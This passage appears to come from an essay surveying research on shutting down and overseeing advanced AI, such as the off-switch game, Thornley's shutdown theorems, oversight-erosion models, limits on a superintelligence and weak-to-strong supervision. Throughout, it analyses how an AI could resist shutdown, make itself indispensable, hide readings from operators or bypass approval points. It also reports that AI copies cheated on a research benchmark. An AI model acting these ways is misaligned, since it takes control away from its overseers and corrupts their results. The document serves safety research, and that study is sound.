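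Deferring wins by 4, because the operator blocks the plan exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the machine might have. If U is the value of the action, the advantage of deferring to a perfectly rational human over the machine's next best option is

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) )

where E stands for the average and P for the probability. In the example this is the smaller of 6 and 4. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks that the action could be either good or bad. Such a machine has a reason to leave its off switch working, for much the same reason that free information never hurts a sensible decision-maker.

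Real operators make mistakes. Say the operator blocks a good plan or approves a bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is now worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*, which beats acting at once as long as *e* is below 0.4. The AI would put up with a rather poor operator. It becomes much less tolerant as it grows more confident:

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | The machine defers if the human errs less than |
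|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 40% of the time |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 5% of the time |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 − 10*e* | 0.1% of the time |

When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the machine defers only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that a completely certain machine defers only to a perfect human.

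### A machine that knows more than its operators

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. No sensible designer would let the toddler switch the car off. On many questions about the grid, the operators of a superintelligence would be in the toddler's position, and a machine that followed the logic of the game would bypass them on those questions. It might be right to do so if its confidence were justified, but the operators would have no independent way to tell whether that confidence was justified.

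A machine has more reason to defer to a human when its plan could do great harm. Suppose a plan gains 10 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01. Acting at once is worth −0.1, and deferring is worth 9.9 − 19.9*e*, where *e* is the operator's error rate, so the machine should defer to an operator who is barely better than a coin toss. But if the machine learns enough to put the chance of disaster at one in 10,000, it will defer only if the error rate is below about 1%. People may do somewhat better than in this example, because they probably take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error this way, and in their model the machine still bypasses a sufficiently unreliable human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

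In the game, the AI is uncertain about what people want. An AI could predict power flows perfectly without knowing whether a region would rather have dark streets or an idle port. Operators may remain better judges of such preferences for longer than they do of power flows, but an AI that had watched the region for ten years might be very sure about the preferences too.

A perfectly sensible operator can also make mistakes for lack of information. The AI may have a sensor reading that the operator hasn't seen, or the operator may know about a repair crew on a line that the AI treats as empty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models such cases and finds that giving either side more information can make the machine defer to the operator more or less. Better control-room displays would therefore not reliably make an AI more willing to defer.

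Designers could deliberately keep the machine unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this reduces performance, because a machine that underrates its own knowledge makes worse choices. The loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from, and a grid AI has a great many. The researchers also acknowledge that in their game the human is the machine's only source of information. If the machine had another source, it might disable the switch, investigate for itself, and then decide whether to go ahead.

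The model's largest assumption is that the machine is trying to serve the human. An AI that pursued cheap electricity for its own sake would learn nothing relevant from an operator's decision to switch it off. It would treat the operator as a hazard, like lightning, and under the model it would have no reason to keep the switch.

### Corrigibility and three theorems

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues proposed a broader aim called corrigibility. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating anyone. It also repairs its safety mechanisms if they break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes or builds other systems. One early approach was to adjust the machine's goals so that shutdown would leave it neither better nor worse off, but such a machine would have no reason to keep its off switch working.

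In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, takes up the narrower task of designing a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last requirement the problem is easy, because a machine that does nothing won't tamper with the button. Thornley proves three theorems about why it is hard to meet all three requirements at once.

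One theorem concerns a machine that can leave its off button alone, make it less likely to be pressed, or make it more likely to be pressed. The theorem assumes that the machine thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers better chances of better outcomes, and doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself. If the machine prefers the outcome in which it stays on, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed, and if it prefers the outcome in which it is off, it will try to get the button pressed. The machine is therefore safe only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

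Another theorem implies that an agent will usually have a reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. For example, an agent that discovers facts might prefer runs with more facts, from 0 up to 5, both among short runs and among long ones. If it is indifferent between a short run with 4 facts and a long run with 3, it must prefer a long run with 4 facts to a short run with 4, so it has a reason to delay shutdown. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other 30 or more, it will have a reason to prevent or cause a shutdown.

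The remaining theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to avoid being shut down later. An agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will, if it faces shutdown tomorrow, give up today's 50 facts to stay on and find the 101. A useful agent has to be patient, so we can't rely on the trouble of tampering to deter it. This is a problem for infrastructure, where a superintelligence would be used largely to plan years ahead.

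Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of having trained a machine to dislike tampering with its off button. An agent punished for blocking a person's path to the button might learn to avoid only that trick, and could still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to stop it when an unprecedented opportunity arose.

Thorstad thinks Thornley has left out the request to shut down. A dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it, other things being equal, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an AI might prefer to stay on and still comply when people ask it to stop, because it cares about their wishes or takes the request as evidence that something is wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorems show that useful machines will resist people's orders. But the point about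 evidence repeats the reasoning of the off-switch game, and it is weakest when the overseers know least, because a confused operator's request might not change the beliefs of a much better informed machine. The machine would then have to comply purely out of regard for the operator's wishes.

### Making a machine indifferent to how long it runs

Thornley's theorems about pairs of runs and about patience both assume complete preferences. For any two options, a machine with complete preferences either prefers one or finds them exactly equal, in which case the slightest improvement to either would make the machine prefer it. People's preferences are often incomplete. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) describes someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, but always chooses mint chocolate chip over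 plain mint.

Thornley would train AI agents to have a gap of this kind between runs of different lengths. Such an agent has preferences between runs that end at the same time, and chooses at random between runs that end at different times. With some further conditions, it will never pay to change how long it is likely to run. Take a badly aligned agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or spend a paperclip's worth of effort on resisting:

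| | Allow shutdown | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if the agent runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that it runs for two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer chooses by the bottom row and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each length is and compares the options separately for each one. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip either way, so it allows shutdown, even though its goal is a bad one. The main attraction is that engineers wouldn't have to get the AI's other goals right on the first attempt.

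There is some evidence that training can keep agents from consistently delaying shutdown. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) gave agents less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button to delay shutdown. On new grids, they scored about 0.75 out of 1 on two measures: how many of the coins available in their chosen time they collected, and how evenly they varied that time. A language model that chose among five written plans scored 1.0 and 0.96. These results are encouraging but come from toy settings, and Cullen and colleagues say larger, more realistic tests should come next.

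The main objection to Thornley's agent is that it would be reckless. Suppose an agent that makes money for its user can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is still on afterwards, it will earn another $100, but theft almost certainly gets it shut down. Honest work therefore brings in $100 on average and theft about $3. Thornley's agent steals anyway, because theft brings in more both if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and if it stays on ($102 rather than $101). Thornley accepts this and replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it. That is reasonable for an agent that handles invoices. A grid AI that ran its transformers too hot to save a little money would also let its operators switch it off, but by then the transformers would have burned out.

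Thorstad adds that longer runs are often better for everyone, so an agent that picks the length of its runs at random wastes opportunities, and the waste has no upper limit. Thornley expects the loss to be smaller in practice, because an agent can rarely be certain how long it will run, whatever it does. It would then behave like a person who is sure that nothing can change their chance of dying at any moment, and such a person would still save and invest.

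Thornley also discusses an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its own off switch because the site is convenient. Several independent switches would solve that, but they would not solve a similar problem in infrastructure. A port AI with no interest in its own survival might scrap the hand-operated cranes because they are expensive to maintain, leaving the port unable to work without the AI. Thornley admits that an agent may also arrange in advance for a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf if some piece of news turns out well, but expects such schemes to use up the agent's resources and be easy to notice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine incomplete preferences with the off-switch game's uncertainty about what people want.

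### Obedient machines and machines without goals

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines shutdown instructability, which requires a machine both to obey shutdown requests and to keep its human overseer vigilant. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever it is needed, and perhaps sometimes when it isn't. A grid AI that obeyed every stop command would still fail to meet the definition if it hid readings that would have led an operator to give one. Obedience also covers any agents the machine has created, so it would not count as obeying if it passed its job to a copy and then switched itself off.

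This is a stricter standard than responding to a button, but Carey and Everitt point out a serious gap in it, which is that the machine can make itself indispensable. If switching it off would do great harm, a vigilant human has no need to ask for shutdown, and the machine stays on without disobeying. The definition also doesn't stop the machine from influencing people's moods, or their instructions about anything other than shutdown.

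In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding the shutdown problem by building a "Scientist AI", which is not an agent and has no goals to protect. It would help researchers understand the world and could serve as a guardrail against AI agents that others build despite the risks. In the coastal region, it might estimate how likely each of the grid AI's plans was to cause serious harm, and a simple mechanism could block any plan whose risk exceeded a set limit.

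The main difficulty is that running a grid requires action, and the Scientist AI only answers questions. If engineers connect its answers directly to the circuit breakers, the combined system is an agent, even if the part that answers questions has no goals. Omohundro's argument could then apply again if operators ask which plan would keep electricity cheapest for ten years. Plans under which they switch the system off in the third year might well cost more, so an accurate answer could be a plan that makes switching it off difficult. Narrower questions would reduce this risk, as would asking separately whether a plan makes shutdown harder. If the Scientist AI serves only as a guardrail, a separate agent still runs the grid, and safety depends on whether the guardrail can recognise a harmful plan from an agent that may be more capable than it is.

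## Models of speed, complexity and physical limits

Even if a machine accepts correction, someone must notice its mistakes and act in time. Pessimists have built models in which people fall behind because too many things can happen or because they happen too fast, while optimists have modeled what would slow the machine down.

### Counting disturbances and responses

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, explained the law of requisite variety with a game. An opponent picks a row of a table, the player sees the row and picks a column, and the outcome is the entry where the two meet. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so the player needs a different column for each row to keep getting the same outcome. With nine rows and three columns, the player can get the same outcome for at most three rows, so there will be at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes over all nine rows, however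 well the player plays.

The law is simpler in bits, where *n* bits stand for a choice among 2ⁿ possibilities. If V_D is the variety of the disturbances, V_R that of the responses and V_O that of the outcomes, then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Suppose 1,024 different things can go wrong on a power grid (10 bits) and its operators have 64 different responses (6 bits). By Ashby's law of requisite variety, at least 10 − 6 = 4 bits of variation remain in the outcome, which means at least 16 different outcomes where the operators wanted one. Better judgement can't reduce this number, because the calculation already assumes that they choose the best response every time. A new invention can't reduce it either, because the law follows from how entries can be arranged in a table, not from experiment.

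Pessimists apply Ashby's law of requisite variety to a superintelligence by treating the AI's actions as the disturbances and its human overseers as the player. The overseers are then limited by how much information they can take in as well as by what they can do. Ashby sets an exercise about a general who faces ten divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers each send 60 two-bit letters a minute for eight hours. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the enemy's variety, so even a brilliant general would miss most of the battle. Ashby likewise put Hitler's power to regulate Germany at one man-power.

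The law is kinder to people than this suggests. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who has to parry every thrust, with a tortoise, whose shell reduces bites and blows of all kinds to almost nothing. A passive buffer like the shell takes a further amount K off the minimum:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R − K

If heavy spinning generators made all 16 kinds of grid disturbance have the same effect, K would be 4 bits and the minimum would fall to zero. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that the popular version of the law, that a controller must match the full variety of its disturbances, is false in general because it leaves out K, the passive buffering. A bacterium survives in a complicated environment with only two actions, moving more or moving less.

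Ashby also considers a controller who only sets the target and leaves the work to an obedient regulator. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control of the outcome. Choosing among eight targets takes three bits, so a handful of engineers could in principle direct a grid with billions of possible states, provided the AI acts as their regulator and uses its enormous variety to pursue the target they set. If it pursues something else, they have to counter that variety with their own. They may not find out for some time which target it is pursuing.

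### The slow chief executive

Aguirre is more concerned with speed. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 435*, retells Aguirre's analogy of a human chief executive who runs at one-fiftieth the speed of the company. A company year passes in about a week of the executive's life. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. When the executive thinks about a question for ten minutes, the staff wait more than eight hours for the answer. The staff mean well, but they have work to do, so they find bureaucratic ways around the executive and end up making the decisions themselves. Clark, who works at Anthropic, calls the analogy "quite persuasive".

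A factor of fifty may be too low. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, and can copy themselves. At 10,000 times human speed, the company year would take 53 minutes.

The analogy is good because nobody in the company has to be disloyal. The executive loses control because waiting is expensive, as it would be for a port or a bank. Chin and colleagues count how often a controller can intervene as part of the controller's variety, so the executive also has too little variety in Ashby's sense.

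The weakness of Aguirre's example is that everything in his imagined company speeds up, including the lorries. An AI running a port might think fifty times faster than the harbour master, but ships would not arrive sooner and cranes would not lift faster, so it would spend much of its extra time waiting. An AI running a payment system would wait much less, because nearly everything it deals with is digital.

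People also already control fast processes by setting rules in advance. A protective relay disconnects a power line in a fraction of a second, using a threshold that engineers chose long before. The executive could likewise set a budget and forbid the sale of any factory without a signature. There could be only a few such rules, because the company would lose fifty of its own hours for every hour the executive spent considering a signature. The staff would also keep asking for fewer rules.

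### Oversight that erodes

Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, published in November, combine variety with time. They argue against the assumption that more capable systems are naturally easier to control. In their model, overseers must be able to distinguish as many kinds of behaviour as the system shows. That number, in bits, is

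V = log₂(1 + *MS*)

where *M* is the system's scope, meaning the size of the range of tasks it might do, and *S* is its capability on a scale from 0 to 1.

The overseers' ability, also measured in bits, grows with investment and shrinks as staff leave, standards drift and developers update the model. Once it falls below V, it also suffers what Li and Lu call erosion, in which the supervisory apparatus itself stops working properly, so the overseers fall behind faster and faster.

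Some invented numbers illustrate this. A grid AI shows 10 bits of behaviour, and its overseers lose 10% of their ability a year, or 30% once it falls below 10 bits and erosion starts. The utility has to add 1 bit a year to keep their ability at 10 bits. It adds 1.5, and their ability settles at 15 bits. Then a budget cut reduces the investment to 0.9 bits a year. Ability drifts below 10 bits and collapses to 0.9/0.3 = 3 bits, enough to tell apart 8 kinds of behaviour where the system shows 1,024. The utility restores the old budget, but ability rises only to 5 bits because erosion continues. To recover, the utility has to add more than 3 bits a year, three times what would have kept oversight intact. Mathematicians call this dependence on the past hysteresis. In Li and Lu's model it appears only if erosion is strong enough and starts sharply enough. Otherwise, oversight declines gradually.

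Li and Lu's result about the burden of oversight is more encouraging. The maximum burden is proportional to log₂(1 + *M*), where *M* is the scope of the tasks, and doesn't depend on the system's capability. Going from a thousand tasks to a million roughly doubles it. Below that maximum, the burden increases with capability, but at most logarithmically. At a scope of a thousand tasks, going from half capability to full capability adds one bit. Li and Lu conclude that the difficulty of deployment depends much more on the job a company gives its AI, which is a product decision, than on the AI's capability.

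This conclusion depends heavily on definitions. Capability does not affect the maximum because *S* cannot exceed 1 and *M* is fixed in advance. People worry, however, that a superintelligence will do things nobody put on the list, in which case greater capability would also increase *M*. Li and Lu accept that the result no longer holds unconditionally if the variety of behaviour follows a different formula. Because their formula is logarithmic, three AIs with a thousand tasks each need about 30 bits of oversight between them, while one AI with all three thousand tasks needs fewer than 12. Few engineers would expect the combined system to be so much easier to oversee. Counting every combination of tasks that the single AI could perform at once brings its figure back up to 30 bits.

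Li and Lu's model is conceptual, and they acknowledge that nobody has verified any of its claims on a real system or estimated its main quantities in a real organization. The closest they come to data is a pair of trials in which reviewers caught between 21% and 30% of errors in a single pass. At those rates, it would take 8 to 13 independent reviews to miss no more than 5% of errors. The trials are good evidence that one reviewer is not enough, but they don't show much about whether oversight collapses suddenly. The model also holds the overseers' productivity constant. If AI auditing tools made overseers more productive as the systems improved, Li and Lu think the race might continue indefinitely.

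They argue most firmly that the power to stop a system has to lie outside whatever the AI is optimizing. They mention the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose safety interlock failed after it had been moved into the machine's own software. By this standard, corrigibility makes an AI more likely to obey its overseers but doesn't make the overseers independent of it.

### Capability and power

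Narayanan and Kapoor would say that models like these leave out the step from capability to power. An AI's capability is what it can work out or carry out when it has the means, while its power is what it is in a position to change. For example, a superb strategist in a locked cell has great capability but very little power.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, published in November, turns a similar idea into a formula. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, writes an agent's impact on the world as

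*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

where *I* is intelligence, *K* is usable knowledge about the task, and *C* is the set of actions the agent can take with its permissions, tools and physical access. All three run from 0 to 1. Luuk calls *C* "control", but it belongs to the AI, so "reach" is a less confusing word for it here. The three terms stand for using intelligence to discover something new, following a known recipe, and simply having one's hand on the lever.

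Halving reach halves the impact because reach appears in every term, while intelligence appears in only one. Even with perfect knowledge, raising *I* from 0 to 1 increases the impact from 2*C* to 3*C*. Luuk's example of intelligence without knowledge is Archimedes, who could not have arrived at relativity because the notation, planetary observations and experiments behind it came many centuries later. Luuk illustrates reach without intelligence with rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm.

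The formula is an accounting device, as Luuk says, and nobody has calibrated it, so the ratio of 3 to 2 means nothing in itself. It also treats intelligence and reach as separate inputs, while pessimists expect a superintelligence to use its intelligence to gain reach by finding a flaw in the software or persuading somebody with a password. Luuk records such gains as increases in *C*, which keeps the formula consistent but leaves open how fast they would happen.

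### Limits on any attacker

*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* summarizes a RAND report in which Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose an optimistic hypothesis: some things are hard for everyone, even a superintelligence, because of limits on computation, information and the manipulation of matter. Some calculations would take any computer too long. No amount of reasoning can recover the result of a coin toss that left no trace, and moving things takes time and energy. A defender who builds on these limits can make every attack slower, easier to notice and require more resources.

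Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine an AI called AIvan trying to read a message between two people, and they raise its abilities in stages until it can invent new physics. At each stage the defenders add another layer of protection, which makes the attack harder. AIvan could get around these layers by persuading a human, but the attempt may fail, and a failed attempt may give the AI away. Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't expect a perfect defence, but the layers give the defenders time to observe and respond.

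Planning may also have a limit. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes an argument by Lawrence that uncertainty grows the further ahead one forecasts, until more computing power no longer helps. This would hamper a forty-step plan to seize power. It would hamper an AI that already ran the infrastructure less, because the AI could steer events as they happened and would rely less on long-range forecasts.

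Pessimists can accept all these limits and reply that they are too far above human abilities to help people keep control. The *If Anyone Builds It* website argues that the same physics that rules out omnipotence permits minds vastly faster than ours. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a related objection, that computational complexity theory is mostly about general methods that solve every instance of a problem as the instances grow. Finding the best possible schedule for a fleet of trucks may be intractable in general, but a port needs only a good schedule for this morning's trucks, and an attacker likewise needs to solve only the particular case it faces.

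Human attackers also get past many existing safeguards, usually through mistakes in how people built or used them. The limits therefore mean that a superintelligence could not do everything, but how well they protect a particular substation has to be established at that substation. Vermeer and Heitzenrater say that their hypothesis still has to be formalized and tested. If that work succeeded, it would have one large advantage over proving a single AI safe, because defences at the substation would also work against a stolen copy or a rival's AI.

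### How much faster a superintelligence would discover things

Luuk gives the most detailed optimistic model, aimed mainly at the idea that a new superintelligence could invent its way to supremacy within days or weeks. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses and has to test them to make progress. Its intelligence β is the probability that it picks the most productive one available. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*, the share of hypotheses in the pool that are productive. Its chance of a productive pick is therefore β + (1 − β)*r*, and the speed advantage of a more intelligent agent over a less intelligent one is

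advantage = [β_high + (1 − β_high)*r*] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)*r*]

If two agents have intelligence levels of 0.9 and 0.1, and 5% of hypotheses are productive, the more intelligent agent succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905 and the other with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. The first is therefore about 6.2 times as likely to succeed. If half the hypotheses were productive, this advantage would be only 1.7, because a guess would succeed half the time. As productive hypotheses become very rare, the advantage approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9 but never exceeds it.

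The ceiling of 9 is the ratio of two numbers that Luuk chose, and nobody has measured where people fall on this scale, so it is less reassuring than it looks. When Luuk tries an agent with a β of 0.0009, the ceiling is 1,000.

Each simulation has 100 real hypotheses, some of which an agent can test only after confirming others, as in a technology tree. Most simulations also include dud hypotheses. In the digital and physical scenarios, agents start with 10% of the hypotheses confirmed and face nine duds for every real one. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital world and 100 in the physical world. Some scenarios add approval points at the ten discoveries on which most others depend. These make a test take 20 times as long in the digital world and 5 times as long in the physical world. Luuk ran every combination 100 times and recorded the average time an agent took to make all the gains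 available to it.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (β = 1) | Advantage of 0.9 over 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% already known, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| 70% already known, three duds per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital with approval points | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
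| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical with approval points | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time in the physical world, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. It wasted almost nothing, but still had to run about nine tests that took 100 units each. If a unit were an hour, the digital agent would finish the same day and the physical one in just over five weeks.

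Approval points cut the superintelligent agent's advantage in the digital world from 8.6 times the ordinary agent's speed to 2.8 times. With them, the superintelligent agent took almost five times as long to finish, while the ordinary agent took only 1.6 times as long because it was already spending most of its time on attempts that failed. The superintelligent agent also left the slow approvals until the end and then had to wait for them.

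In the first two rows, adding duds raised the advantage from 1.8 to 7.5, but only because the ordinary agent got slower. Luuk concludes that intelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is hard, and that in the physical world a hard search means slow tests. On this view, anyone who predicts a very fast takeover through new physical inventions has to explain how the tests could be done so quickly. Luuk concedes that the argument is much weaker in purely digital settings, where tests can be quick even when the search is hard.

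The result depends most on the assumption that a test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. A superintelligence might build better instruments, or design one experiment that settles twenty questions. Luuk replies that a new method has to be tested as well, which is true, but the agent only has to test it once and can then use it for everything that follows. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation doesn't capture this, and that it also leaves out competition between developers and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. The figure of 902 is therefore best read as an illustration of the uncontroversial point that physical work takes time, and how much time is still an open question.

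### When the AI already runs the infrastructure

In the simulation, an approval point only adds a delay. Nobody refuses a request, and the agent cannot forge an approval or persuade the approver to hurry. A real approval point would have to stop bad plans as well as slow them down. If an approver recognized a harmful plan 30% of the time, as the better reviewers did in Li and Lu's figures, 70% of such plans would still go through after the delay. Two independent approvers would let through 49%. A superintelligence's plans would probably be harder to judge than the work in those trials.

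The agent might also bypass the approval point. Luuk considers the claim that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw leading to its most important controls, and that a superintelligence would find it. If so, Luuk says, restricting an AI's access would be futile and only alignment would be left. Luuk replies that success depends on the particular system, because the attacker has to find the flaw, get the access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responds. That is a fair answer about an outsider, but the AI that runs the coastal region's grid would have a considerable head start after years inside the system with the manuals and maintenance records.

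Some services cannot wait for approval. When the region's largest power station fails, the batteries have about a second to respond, so people can only approve the rules in advance. A new berthing plan or a change to the relay settings could wait until morning. For decisions in between, the burden of approval depends on how many people insist on seeing. If the region's AIs made a million decisions a day and one in a thousand needed ten minutes of human attention, reviewing them would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. At one in a hundred, it would take more than 200. A region could afford either number of staff, but a rival port with no approvals would load its ships sooner. Luuk expects commercial pressure to widen what AI systems may do and gradually remove approval points that slow them down. This is how Aguirre's company gets around its chief executive. In Li and Lu's model, a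 modest cut in the number of approvers could be enough to start a collapse.

Luuk's argument about slow experiments also assumes that the AI has something left to discover. One of the paper's routes to catastrophe, "disaster waiting to happen", requires no invention, because a dangerous control already exists behind a narrow authorization boundary. In the coastal region, the AIs are inside that boundary, so their reach *C* is large from the start. By Luuk's formula, large reach produces large impact even with no intelligence. The AIs could cause a blackout in January without running any experiments. So once an AI runs the infrastructure, Luuk's model supports the pessimists about sabotage with existing controls, although it still supports the optimists about anything that requires a new physical technology.

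The distinction between capability and power is still useful, but the owners have now handed over much of the power and can decide only how finely to divide it. For example, an AI running a power grid might be free to disconnect any one district, but need two people to turn physical keys before it could disconnect more than three at once. Luuk recommends this kind of arrangement, which he calls "physics in the loop", and acknowledges that it doesn't cover every case. Limits on an agent's reach and knowledge come too late if it can bypass the safeguards and act immediately, as with machine-speed financial transfers that have no independent physical check.

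Vermeer and Heitzenrater's limits would still hold. For example, no grid AI could send more power down a line than the line can carry. Their hope that operators would notice an attack early is more doubtful, because the AI would supply the data on the operators' screens. It would help to have instruments independent of the AI and people who still knew how to read them.

All of these defences take time to install. Luuk observes that if an AI improves itself very quickly, nobody will be able to limit it while it runs, so the barriers have to be in place beforehand. If it improves slowly, there is time to build them. The extra time that Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe amounts to days or weeks during an attack, while rebuilding a region's substations and payment systems would take years. AI could speed up the work by helping to design the defences. Some people would also use one superintelligence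 to restrain another, which would help only if the two did not cooperate. Without such help, much depends on whether a region installs its approval points before it connects the AI. Approval points installed beforehand are part of the project's cost, but adding them later means persuading the port's customers to accept slower service as protection against something that hasn't happened.

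## Experiments in which weaker overseers supervise stronger systems

A reviewer who catches at most 30% of errors, as in Li and Lu's figures, would be a poor overseer for a superintelligence. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, usually with help from AI. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. In its experiment, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on difficult tasks than the assistant or the people did alone.

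Most questions about running a port or a grid have no machine-checked proof that would give a weak judge certainty. Researchers also have no superintelligence to practise on, so they create an artificial gap between judge and system by having a small AI model judge a larger one or by withholding information from the judge. They choose questions to which they already know the answers.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

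AI developers train their models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If a model knows more than the people rating it, some of the ratings will be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the people:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers, which made it a passable but unreliable supervisor.
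2. The supervisor labelled new questions, getting some wrong, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to see how well it could have done.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the larger one had recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor)

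If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has closed 15/30, or one half, of the gap between the supervisor and the copy. Burns and colleagues typically found a share of about one half on 22 sets of language tasks, with GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. They could raise the share to nearly 80% by also rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels.

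A student can outdo its supervisor in this way because it already has the skills the task requires. GPT-4 had already learned a great deal about language, and mostly correct labels were enough to show it which task the researchers meant. The method worked much worse on predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, where the student usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. This is worrying because developers use such predictions to train their chatbots. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse as it picked up the supervisor's mistakes, and the researchers would have needed the correct answers to tell when to stop training.

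Burns and colleagues give two reasons their setup may be easier than supervising a superintelligence. Their large models were trained on human writing that already included human-level answers to similar questions, while there are no written superhuman answers for a superintelligence to learn from. A superintelligence would also probably be very good at predicting human mistakes. If trained on its operators' ratings, it might learn to produce grid plans that look safe to them, because appearing safe is easier to learn from ratings than being safe.

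AI has since made rapid progress on this problem. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a small pair of models and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the copies' best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. When the researchers tried one of the copies' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

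The copies of Claude also cheated, and the researchers disqualified those entries. One copy found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it had the student pick that answer without using the teacher. The copies could make fast progress because a server with the correct answers scored every attempt, and Anthropic says it chose the problem because it suited automation. People overseeing a superintelligence would not have the correct answers to the most important questions, though they could use methods that had worked on questions with known answers.

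### Two AIs and a less informed judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training two equally capable AIs to argue for opposite answers, with a weaker judge picking the winner and training rewarding it. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when the opponent is looking for the flaw. For example, an operator who can't evaluate a whole plan for the power grid may still be able to check one AI's claim that the plan overloads a particular line at six o'clock.

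Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The judges saw only the debate and chose between two answers. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

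| Help the judge received | AI judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. If this held for superintelligent debaters, their skill at persuasion would help the overseer judge more accurately.

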